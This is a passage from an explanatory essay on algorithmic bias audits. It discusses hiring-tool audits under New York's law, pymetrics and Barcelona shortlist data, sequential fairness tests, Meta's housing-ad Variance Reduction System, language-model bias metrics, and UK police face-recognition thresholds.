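Lam and colleagues mention a stronger remedy, in which the government selects the auditor. The company could still pay for the audit, but it could no longer pick an auditor it expected to be lenient.

### Assurance audits

Setting the criteria in advance also limits how much a friendly auditor can favour the company. Lam and colleagues propose an assurance audit, modelled on financial auditing, in which a trained auditor judges a product against a published list of requirements. The company submits evidence for each requirement. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, and then publishes a verdict on each requirement and an overall verdict.

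Their criteria for New York hiring tools go beyond the city's impact ratios. The company must define the data it used and justify what it counts as a favourable outcome. It must also have assessed the risks of bias and given responsibility for them to someone with the power to influence changes to the product.

The parts of the audit are supposed to inform each other. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact applicants on the first page of results, the auditor checking the statistics should ask whether the impact ratio reflects who reaches that page. An auditor who received only a spreadsheet of scores might not think to ask this question.

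Lam and colleagues prefer audits in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. They argue that auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge their own work. That concern is reasonable, but their solution leaves the company to choose the data. They accept that direct testing by auditors may protect better against rubber-stamping, and that companies could study the published criteria to game the audit.

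A pass also means less than it may seem to. A clean opinion from an accountant means that a company has presented its accounts fairly, not that it made money. Similarly, BABL AI's passes for Harver concerned the quality of the vendor's testing rather than the size of its impact ratios. Investors have had a long time to learn how to read an accountant's opinion, but Lam and colleagues warn that bias auditing has no settled vocabulary, so even a "pass" or "fail" may be hard to interpret.

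## What changes after the audit

Even a sound audit describes a program and its applicants at a single point in time. The insurer's audit dates from October, and the claims analyst applied in March. In those five months the vendor could have released a new version of the program, and a different mix of people could have started applying. The insurer could also have moved its cut-off or hired a recruiter who treats the scores differently. Any of these can change the women's impact ratio.

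### A new version of the model

A new version can give a different score to an unchanged résumé. Suppose the vendor retrains the program on the past year's hires, and the new version takes more points off for gaps between jobs. Fewer women get through and their ratio falls, although the product has the same name and the insurer has done nothing. New York schedules audits by the calendar, so a vendor that updates its program every month could release a dozen versions between audits. If the product runs on another company's language model, the vendor may not control when the model changes.

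Updates can also reduce a disparity. The best-known example is from face analysis. Buolamwini's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products on the same photographs in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

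The follow-up added two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4%, and that of Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company, was 22.5%. Being named in public probably pushed the first three companies to act. But Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores, so the comparison shows that they were behind in August 2018, not whether they had improved less. The first three companies also knew which set of photographs the first audit had used and could have prepared for it. All these figures are eight years old and don't show how the products on sale now perform.

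### A different pool of applicants

The ratio can move a long way while the program stays exactly the same. Suppose the insurer's program advances 60% of applicants with insurance experience and 20% of those without, whatever their sex. At the time of the audit, half of the men and half of the women have experience. The insurer then advertises on a website for women returning to work, and 1,000 more women without insurance experience apply:

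| | Men | Women at the audit | Women after the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With experience | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Without experience | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Advanced | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Women's impact ratio | | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The ratio is now below the four-fifths threshold, although 200 more women get through than before. An employer that looked only at the ratio might cancel the advertisement.

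The opposite can happen too. If women with weaker résumés stop applying, perhaps because they have heard that the insurer rarely interviews people like them, the women's ratio rises and the program looks fairer. Comparing men and women with the same experience would show that the program had not changed in either case, but only if someone had recorded that experience.

### A different cut-off

An employer that is short of staff may lower its cut-off, and one with too many applicants may raise it. When two groups' scores have the same spread but one group's average is lower, that group's selection rate falls relative to the other's as the cut-off rises. Suppose men average 60 points and women 58, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.94 at a cut-off of 50, 0.84 at 60 and 0.67 at 75.

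The cut-off can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A recruiter who always interviews the 50 highest scorers applies a higher cut-off when 1,000 people apply than when 500 do. An audit of applications from a quiet month may therefore give a more favourable ratio than an audit of a busy month would.

### The people who act on the score

A published hiring audit usually covers only the program's recommendations, but a recruiter may decide whom to interview. Suppose the program recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The recruiter adds ten men the program rejected and drops four women it recommended, so she interviews 50 men and 36 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 1 for the program's recommendations but 0.72 for the interviews.

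Vendors and employers often present human review as a safeguard, assuming that a recruiter will notice and correct a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025; not the team that audited pymetrics) tested that assumption on 528 people in 1,526 hiring scenarios, for jobs ranging from usher to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The study compared White men with Black, Asian or Hispanic men who had similarly good work histories. The candidates' names and club memberships suggested their race.

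Some scenarios came with no recommendation. In others, a simulated AI recommended the groups equally, favoured one moderately, or favoured one completely. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring how strongly real language models preferred White candidates, and also tested the same bias in reverse.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured neither group. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time, whether the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them in some circumstances, and previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

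Before the screening task, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links two ideas, in this case race and status. Taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by 13%.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting a recommendation, and they did not have to work with the people they chose. A recruiter who saw a program reject an obviously excellent applicant might well overrule it. But many real decisions are close, and a small influence matters most in those. The result also suggests a problem with New York's law, which does not cover an employer that gives the score and the recruiter's own judgement equal weight. If the recruiter has seen the score, it may have influenced her judgement.

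People using the software can also add a disparity that the software lacks. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using its job applications and employment records. The company wanted more diversity, but algorithmic recruitment reduced it. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to how managers responded to the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm. Unlike the experiment, the study covers real jobs, but because it relies on records, other changes at the company may have contributed to the result.

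The two results point in different directions, and Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. To know what happens to applicants, an auditor therefore needs a record of both the AI's recommendation and the recruiter's decision.

### Five years of shortlists in Barcelona

An audit from August 2026 covers a whole hiring process over several years. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. She heads Eticas.ai, the auditing company that wants New York to drop its 2% exclusion. She argues for continuous evaluation supported by independent providers, a service that a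 company like hers could sell.

She divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a member of staff.
3. The staff member turns the employer's requirements into search terms.
4. She searches the platform.
5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. She reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and makes the final choice.

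The agency kept no record of the search terms or of the reasons for leaving anyone out. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. TalentClue kept its matching and ranking methods secret, even from the agency.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. That is an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists for particular kinds of job were less equal:

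| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women aged 46 to 55 also had a ratio of 0.77 when compared with men of the same age.

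Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of overall rates, like New York's, would have found the system non-discriminatory. The comparison is a little unfair, because a New York audit covers the tool's selections, not the final hires, and doesn't end in a verdict on discrimination. The city's law may not apply to this kind of search, since it exempts software that looks through a résumé bank for people to approach. But her main point holds, because hiring was nearly equal overall even though women were at a clear disadvantage in the shortlists for full-time jobs.

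The data cannot show what caused that disadvantage because they contain nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. The men on the shortlists may have been better qualified for those jobs, or the staff or the platform may have favoured them. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's own preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because staff decide which vacancies to match people with. But elsewhere she refers to the role a candidate "applied to", which suggests that candidates had some choice.

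One person can appear in many entries, so a significance test that treats the entries as independent will overstate how certain a result is. According to the paper, 24% of records lack the candidate's sex, but it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and for women, which would leave less than 4% unlabelled. The two figures are probably counts of different things.

Some of the most striking results have the weakest evidence behind them. The agency's staff shortlisted non-binary candidates at 0.295 times the men's rate, but there were only 285 non-binary candidates. None of them reached an employer, which could be chance. Only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates reached one, and at that rate a group of 285 would have no one forwarded nearly a quarter of the time. The data include no candidates aged 55 and over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The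 process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The results over time show most clearly how quickly an audit can go out of date. In 2017, the shortlisting rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women. By 2022, the gap was under 1.3 points. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap measured in points shrinks automatically when both rates fall. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The lower rates therefore account for much of the change but not all of it, since the gap would have narrowed only to about 3.3 points if the ratio had stayed at 0.69.

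Nobody documented a new model or a deliberate attempt to help women during those years. Galdón-Clavell suggests that more people were competing for each vacancy, but she can't tell whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates changed. The 2017 figure covers only four months. Still, an auditor who calculated the ratio in 2017 would probably have reported adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, while an auditor in 2022 would not.

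### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

If the insurer ran a significance test on its applicants every week and investigated as soon as a result was significant, it would get many false alarms. If it tests each week's applicants separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Adding each week's applicants to all the earlier ones and retesting the total lowers that chance, because the tests share data, but only to about one in three.

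One solution is to make the test stricter each week. The insurer could allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the first week and halve it every week after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. By the tenth week, however, the limit would be about 0.005%, and only a very large gap would set off the alarm.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a sequential test, meaning one that remains valid however often the auditor looks at the results. It works like a series of bets. A sceptic who thinks the program favours men starts with $1. The program assesses one man and one woman at a time, and after each pair her money is multiplied by

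1 + λ × (m − w)

- m is 1 if the program advances the man, and 0 if it does not.
- w is the same for the woman.
- λ is the share of her money that she stakes, which she must choose before seeing the result.

If she stakes a quarter of her money, it grows by 25% when only the man gets through and shrinks by 25% when only the woman does. Otherwise it stays the same. If the program advances men and women at the same rate, her gains and losses balance on average. In that case, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, even if she bets for years and checks her balance after every bet. The insurer can therefore raise an alarm when she reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. To lower that chance to 1%, it would wait until she had $100.

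If the program advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the sceptic will reach $20 after about 90 pairs on average. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. In the full method, she adjusts λ as results come in and can make it negative to bet that the program favours women.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but only when it raised false alarms more than half the time. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and nearly always detected an unfair model sooner than the corrected version of the repeated test. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, much as a vendor's update might. All the tests took longer to react, but the betting test still did best.

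The method is certain to detect a gap eventually only if the gap lasts, so it could miss one that opened in March and closed in April. In its basic form, it also reacts to any lasting difference in rates, however small. Chugg and colleagues describe a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. An insurer that preferred the four-fifths rule could replace m − w with 0.8 × m − w and bet only that the result is positive on average. The sceptic could then expect to make money only if the women's rate was less than 0.8 times the men's.

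An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The women who answered the insurer's advertisement could have triggered one even though the program treated them as it treated men. The insurer could avoid that by pairing each woman with a man who had similar experience.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A court settlement required Meta, which owns Facebook, to undergo repeated checks. In June 2022, the US government sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms used race, sex and other protected characteristics to help decide who saw housing advertisements. It was the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta settled within days. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time, and agreed to build a system it called the Variance Reduction System,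 according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with the people who did. "Variance" here is the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another to make the two match:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

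If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta's system checks the variance while the advertisement is running. If one group is seeing the advertisement too little, the system changes the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf in the auctions that decide which ads each user sees. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes, the method that New York forbids in its bias audits.

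Every four months, Meta had to report how many housing advertisements stayed within the agreed limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. These are for advertisements shown at least 300 times:

| Limit on variance | Share of advertisements required to meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
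| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, but it had calculated them from totals Meta supplied. It also created artificial data to check the method and found that the results depended on how sure Meta had to be before assigning someone a race.

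Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought each advertisement twice, at $20 a copy, and labelled only one copy as housing, which switched the system on. Advertisers have to label real housing advertisements, and Meta may reject unlabelled ones, so the researchers used six advertisements for other things, including golf, a hair product and two universities. With repeats, this made 18 comparisons by race and 18 by sex.

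Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system, so there was less to correct. The system therefore seems to work as designed, though the test somewhat overstates how well. The researchers did not know the true make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that had the system switched on, and those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average.

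Meta's system made the audience more balanced, but the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement than before. Imana and colleagues then split the budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women and ran a separate campaign for each group. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost, so balancing the audience did not require reaching fewer people.

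Meta could also meet the targets without helping many people. The targets are based on showings rather than individuals, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every advertisement the same weight, whatever its size. To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political advertisements and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of showings. The settlement lets the same share, 19%, of the more widely shown housing advertisements exceed the 10% limit for race. The researchers did not find that Meta had neglected its largest advertisements, but Guidehouse's calculation would not have revealed such neglect.

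Meta chose to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. Black users received 60–65% of the showings with the system off and 43–44% with the housing label, close to their estimated share of the eligible audience. With the employment or credit label, they received 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one advertisement, repeated three times, but the system appeared to change delivery much less under the employment and credit labels, for which no court had set a target.

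## Whether audit results predict outcomes in use

Researchers could check Meta's figures independently because anyone can buy an advertisement. Hiring software is harder to check from outside. The insurer knows which applicants its program rejected, but outsiders have rarely been able to compare an audit with the system's later decisions.

### What a proper test would need

To test whether audits predict outcomes, a researcher would need to compare the audit results of many systems with the same systems' later outcomes. A labour agency might collect women's impact ratios from the latest audits of 50 hiring programs, then calculate the ratios for everyone those programs assessed over the following year. The usual measure of agreement between the two sets of ratios is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r near 1 would mean that the programs with the best audits also had the best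 outcomes, while an r near 0 would mean that the audits were little help in telling better programs from worse ones.

The agency would need many programs to estimate r precisely. If r were 0.5 across eight programs, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.32 to 0.89. With 50 programs, it would run from 0.26 to 0.68.

Even a high correlation would not be enough, because audits can rank programs correctly and still flatter all of them:

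| Program | Ratio in the audit | Ratio in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Here the correlation (r) is 1, but all three programs passed the audit and then fell below the four-fifths threshold in use. The agency should therefore also count how many of the programs that passed the audit later fell below the threshold.

No study appears to have compared audit results with outcomes in use for commercial systems that make decisions about people. pymetrics could probably make this comparison, since its process was to test each model before release and it has records of the applicants those models assessed. The 2026 study of its records made the outcomes public, but the pre-release test results have not been published.

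### Four years of pymetrics recommendations

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The applications came from 3,372,132 people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

For each application, the records show whether pymetrics recommended the applicant. The researchers used a cut-off at the 50th percentile, one of the two at which the company tested its models before release. With every job merged, the results look good:

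| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Every ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, which agrees with an analysis that pymetrics's own researchers had published in 2023.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They flagged a position if a group's impact ratio there was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant (z of at least 1.96). They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they were testing hundreds of positions.

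| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Flagged before the correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Flagged after the correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Group's applications to the flagged positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Group's members who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |

The share of applications affected is much higher than the share of positions flagged because some flagged positions attracted many applicants. Fewer than a quarter of the positions flagged for Black applicants account for 80% of the affected applications. An agency with limited staff could therefore cover most of these applications by investigating about 20 positions.

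Merging the jobs within one occupation was usually enough to hide the disparity. Across 48 computing positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but the researchers flagged eight of those positions after the correction. In sales, they flagged only two of 64.

Some accounts of the study confuse applications with applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position, but 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions, and the share of applicants is 31%. The summary also says that the AI "discriminated" in those positions, but the study measured adverse impact, which an employer may be able to justify.

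Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

### What the records leave out

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect their totals to be too low, since some of these applicants must be Black or Asian and have applied to flagged positions, and other positions had too little data to test. This is a good argument about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who did not state their race may have fared differently from those who did.

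Hiring also depended on the employers, who received the recommendations (some in three or five bands instead of two) and decided for themselves whom to interview. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so the researchers assume that recruiters rarely looked at anyone pymetrics had not recommended. That seems reasonable, but recruiters rejected many of the people it did recommend, and their choices could have narrowed or widened the gap.

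US law does not cover all of these jobs. The United States is the most common country in the records, but more than half of the applicants have no recorded country, and the most common city is London. The four-fifths ratio can be calculated for a job anywhere, but a low ratio for a job in London has no legal weight under Title VII.

### Why the vendor's earlier results looked clean

The published totals looked clean entirely because they merged records across jobs. The same records pass when merged but fail in many individual jobs. Barcelona's nearly equal hiring totals concealed the same problem. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, calls this the major difference from earlier work. She adds that the earlier research covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas.

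But merging cannot explain why so many individual positions failed. Under the process that outside researchers examined in 2020, pymetrics tested every model on a "bias group" of past players and required a ratio of at least 0.8 before giving the model to any employer.

Chance is not a good explanation either. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction should keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions, or roughly four of the 82. Some models could have passed the vendor's test by luck, but only if their true ratios were close to 0.8.

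The disparities in the flagged positions were large. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 Black applications at the most selected group's rate, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Even if pymetrics had recommended every application from the most selected group, the ratio of the Black rate to that group's rate would be only 0.71. If it recommended 65% of that group's applications, it recommended about 36% of the Black applications, a ratio of 0.56. A model with a long-run ratio that low on the bias group would almost never pass a test on 10,000 players.

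The most likely explanation is therefore that the applicants played differently from the bias group, many of whom had applied for other kinds of work. If so, the same model could treat the groups alike in the test but unequally in use.

Bana suspects that some habits of play are proxies for race, and that models trained on an employer's current staff favour people who resemble those staff. One of the games measures appetite for risk by having players inflate balloons, and she notes that poor people may see risk differently. She stresses that this is a guess and that the study has no causal evidence. Her guess could explain why a model prefers one group, but a bias group that resembled the applicants should have revealed the preference before release.

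The explanation is unproven because nobody outside the company has seen the flagged models' scores on the bias group. Staff may have released some models that had not passed, or the company may have changed its test during the four years. The study does not report what happened to the flagged models, so it is also unclear whether pymetrics's checks after launch missed the disparities or caught them late.

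### Rejection by one employer after another

The same records show a problem that an audit of a single employer can't detect. pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reuses them when she applies elsewhere. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. If the insurer and a bank share a model, an applicant to both will get the same score from each, though she may think she has two chances.

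The applications in the data rarely shared a model. More often, different models judged an applicant's same game results in similar ways. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, so four positions deciding independently would all reject the same person about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). In the records, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were rejected by all four.

Few people applied often enough for this to matter. About 84% applied to only one position, and 522 people applied to exactly ten. Pymetrics rejected about 20 of those 522 (4%) every time. Other vendors' software may also have screened applicants elsewhere, but the records do not cover that.

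Some of the excess could reflect sensible decisions, since several employers acting independently may all turn down a weak applicant. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability. Their comparison with the invented résumés sent to large US employers does not show whether weak applicants explain the excess, because the designers of that experiment made the résumés about equally attractive. Rejections there would look fairly independent even if recruiters were good at spotting weak applicants. The simulation provides stronger evidence, because when pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. By the vendor's standards, everyone in the sample suited some job.

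Every employer using a vendor's system could have an impact ratio of 1 while the same people failed at all of them, and even a perfect audit of one employer's program would not reveal this. Detecting it requires tracking applicants across employers, which the vendor can do but its customers cannot. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to consider using their investigative powers to obtain the necessary records from vendors.

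### Tests of bias in language models

Research on language models comes closer to a proper test of whether audit results predict outcomes in use, because a researcher can run many models through both a bias test and a realistic task. These tasks still only simulate use.

The early work concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. A popular test, WEAT, measures whether male words lie closer to words about careers than female words do. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues checked whether WEAT predicted bias in programs built on the embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They made embeddings more or less biased, then used them in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT scores had a moderately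 high correlation with the programs' bias in a handful of conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most.

Later studies found that the correlation can depend on whether the two tests use the same words or text. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison using the same words in both tests. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed near zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation nearly disappeared when the two measures came from different sets of text, with one measure accounting for only 2.5% of the variation in the other.

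*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short, artificial tests with writing tasks that people give to chatbots. In one of the short tests, a model reads a sentence about a physician and a secretary and decides which of them "he" or "she" refers to. For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of typical product users and exercises for people learning English. The researchers checked, for example, how often each model made the nurse a woman.

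Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. But it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons on the writing tasks, where a random choice would have been right in about three. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories did little to predict the result for language exercises. The models are now old, and the study covered only stereotypes about sex and occupation, but its results cast doubt on choosing a model by its score on a general bias test.

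The study nearest to hiring is by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* They asked ten models to rate résumés and student essays, then simulated an employer or school that could choose only the top few. These are the correlations between three measures of bias in the scores and the resulting gap in selection rates:

| Measure of bias | Résumés | Essays |
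|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups' average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Difference between the groups' whole score distributions (earth mover's distance) | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Average scores predicted almost nothing about outcomes for résumés. For example, if four men score 70, 70, 70 and 10, and four women all score 55, both groups average 55, but an employer who interviews the three highest scorers would interview only men. The résumé scores in the study were similarly lopsided, with a few very low scores, whereas the essay scores were more balanced.

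The rank-biserial correlation compares each man's score with each woman's. In the example, the man scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and the woman in four, which gives 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5 in the men's favour. The correlation predicted the selections well, but the test favoured it because the simulated employer chose people by ranking the same models' scores. The study therefore shows that an auditor should measure what the employer will do with the scores, but not that the result would hold for new applicants.

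*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In the first part, each model saw only a surname and divided 100 points among universities or schools of different prestige. In the second, it scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed.

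Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more points than common surnames in the high-status categories, the largest gap of any model, but its decisions barely changed with the surname. For five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between the gap in points and the effect on decisions was 0.20, but with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The main set of profiles also came with explicit scoring weights, which may have left the models little room to use the surname.

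Audit results can overstate or understate discrimination in use. A model can show a strong stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions, as Gemini did here, or give men and women equal average scores and still fill every interview place with men. In Karvonen and Marks's results, racial gaps appeared once the prompt described a real employer. The insurer should therefore test the model on the task it will perform, using the insurer's own instructions and cut-off.

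### Face recognition in tests and in police use

Face recognition testers know the right answers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has for years tested algorithms that vendors submit. Those results should be easier to apply to actual use than a hiring audit's. UK police searches are a good case because they use a product from Cognitec, whose algorithms NIST has also tested.

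Police compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (December 4, 2025). A program lists the people who look most similar, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must check any match.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the version in use. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures. When the program accepted the closest match, however weak, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so it worked almost perfectly for every group.

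The groups differed when the person was not in the collection. An operator can set a threshold so that the program lists only people above a certain similarity score. These are the shares of searches that wrongly listed somebody, along with the share that found the right person when that person was there:

| Threshold | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
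| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

An auditor who tested only at 0.90 would have found no false matches. At that setting, the program still found the right person less often for Black volunteers (87%) than for White (91%) or Asian (98%) volunteers.

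At 0.80, the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for White women, and the press picked up this comparison. The multiple is very uncertain because the rate for White women is so close to zero and the test included only 60 Black women and 82 White women. At 0.70, the multiple is only about five, but the gap is 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to disclose the threshold in use. But the Home Office says the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the program reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the disparities are large.

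Police experience suggests that the laboratory figures do not carry over exactly to use. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police had known of the bias for more than a year. The council ordered a higher threshold to reduce it, but forces complained of losing leads and persuaded it to reverse the order a month later. Briefly's summary of the investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reports that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

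That is a far bigger drop than the laboratory test would suggest, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Most of the potential matches that disappeared may have been wrong, or real CCTV images may score lower than the volunteers' sharp photographs, so that the higher threshold removed many correct matches too. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

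Who is wrongly listed first also depends on whom the police search for. In the balanced test at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly listed first. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the race and sex of people arrested, the figure fell to 9%, still far above Black women's 1% share of arrests. This estimate assumes a collection with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.

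NIST's tests partly agree with the laboratory's. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that West African women aged 65 and over had the most false matches in NIST's tests of Cognitec's algorithms. The UK test also found the highest rate among Black women, but very few false matches for people over 41, possibly because only a quarter of its custody pictures showed people over 40, so older volunteers had fewer lookalikes. Cognitec's algorithms also improved clearly in NIST's tests between 2018 and 2024, so a good score for the latest one would not have shown how well the older version that the police were using performed.

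The laboratory found that the threshold had a similar effect in another vendor's product, NEC's NeoFace, which police use to scan crowds. Computer Weekly reports that false matches were rare at the setting the laboratory recommended, but that at lower thresholds they were more common for Black people than for White or Asian people.

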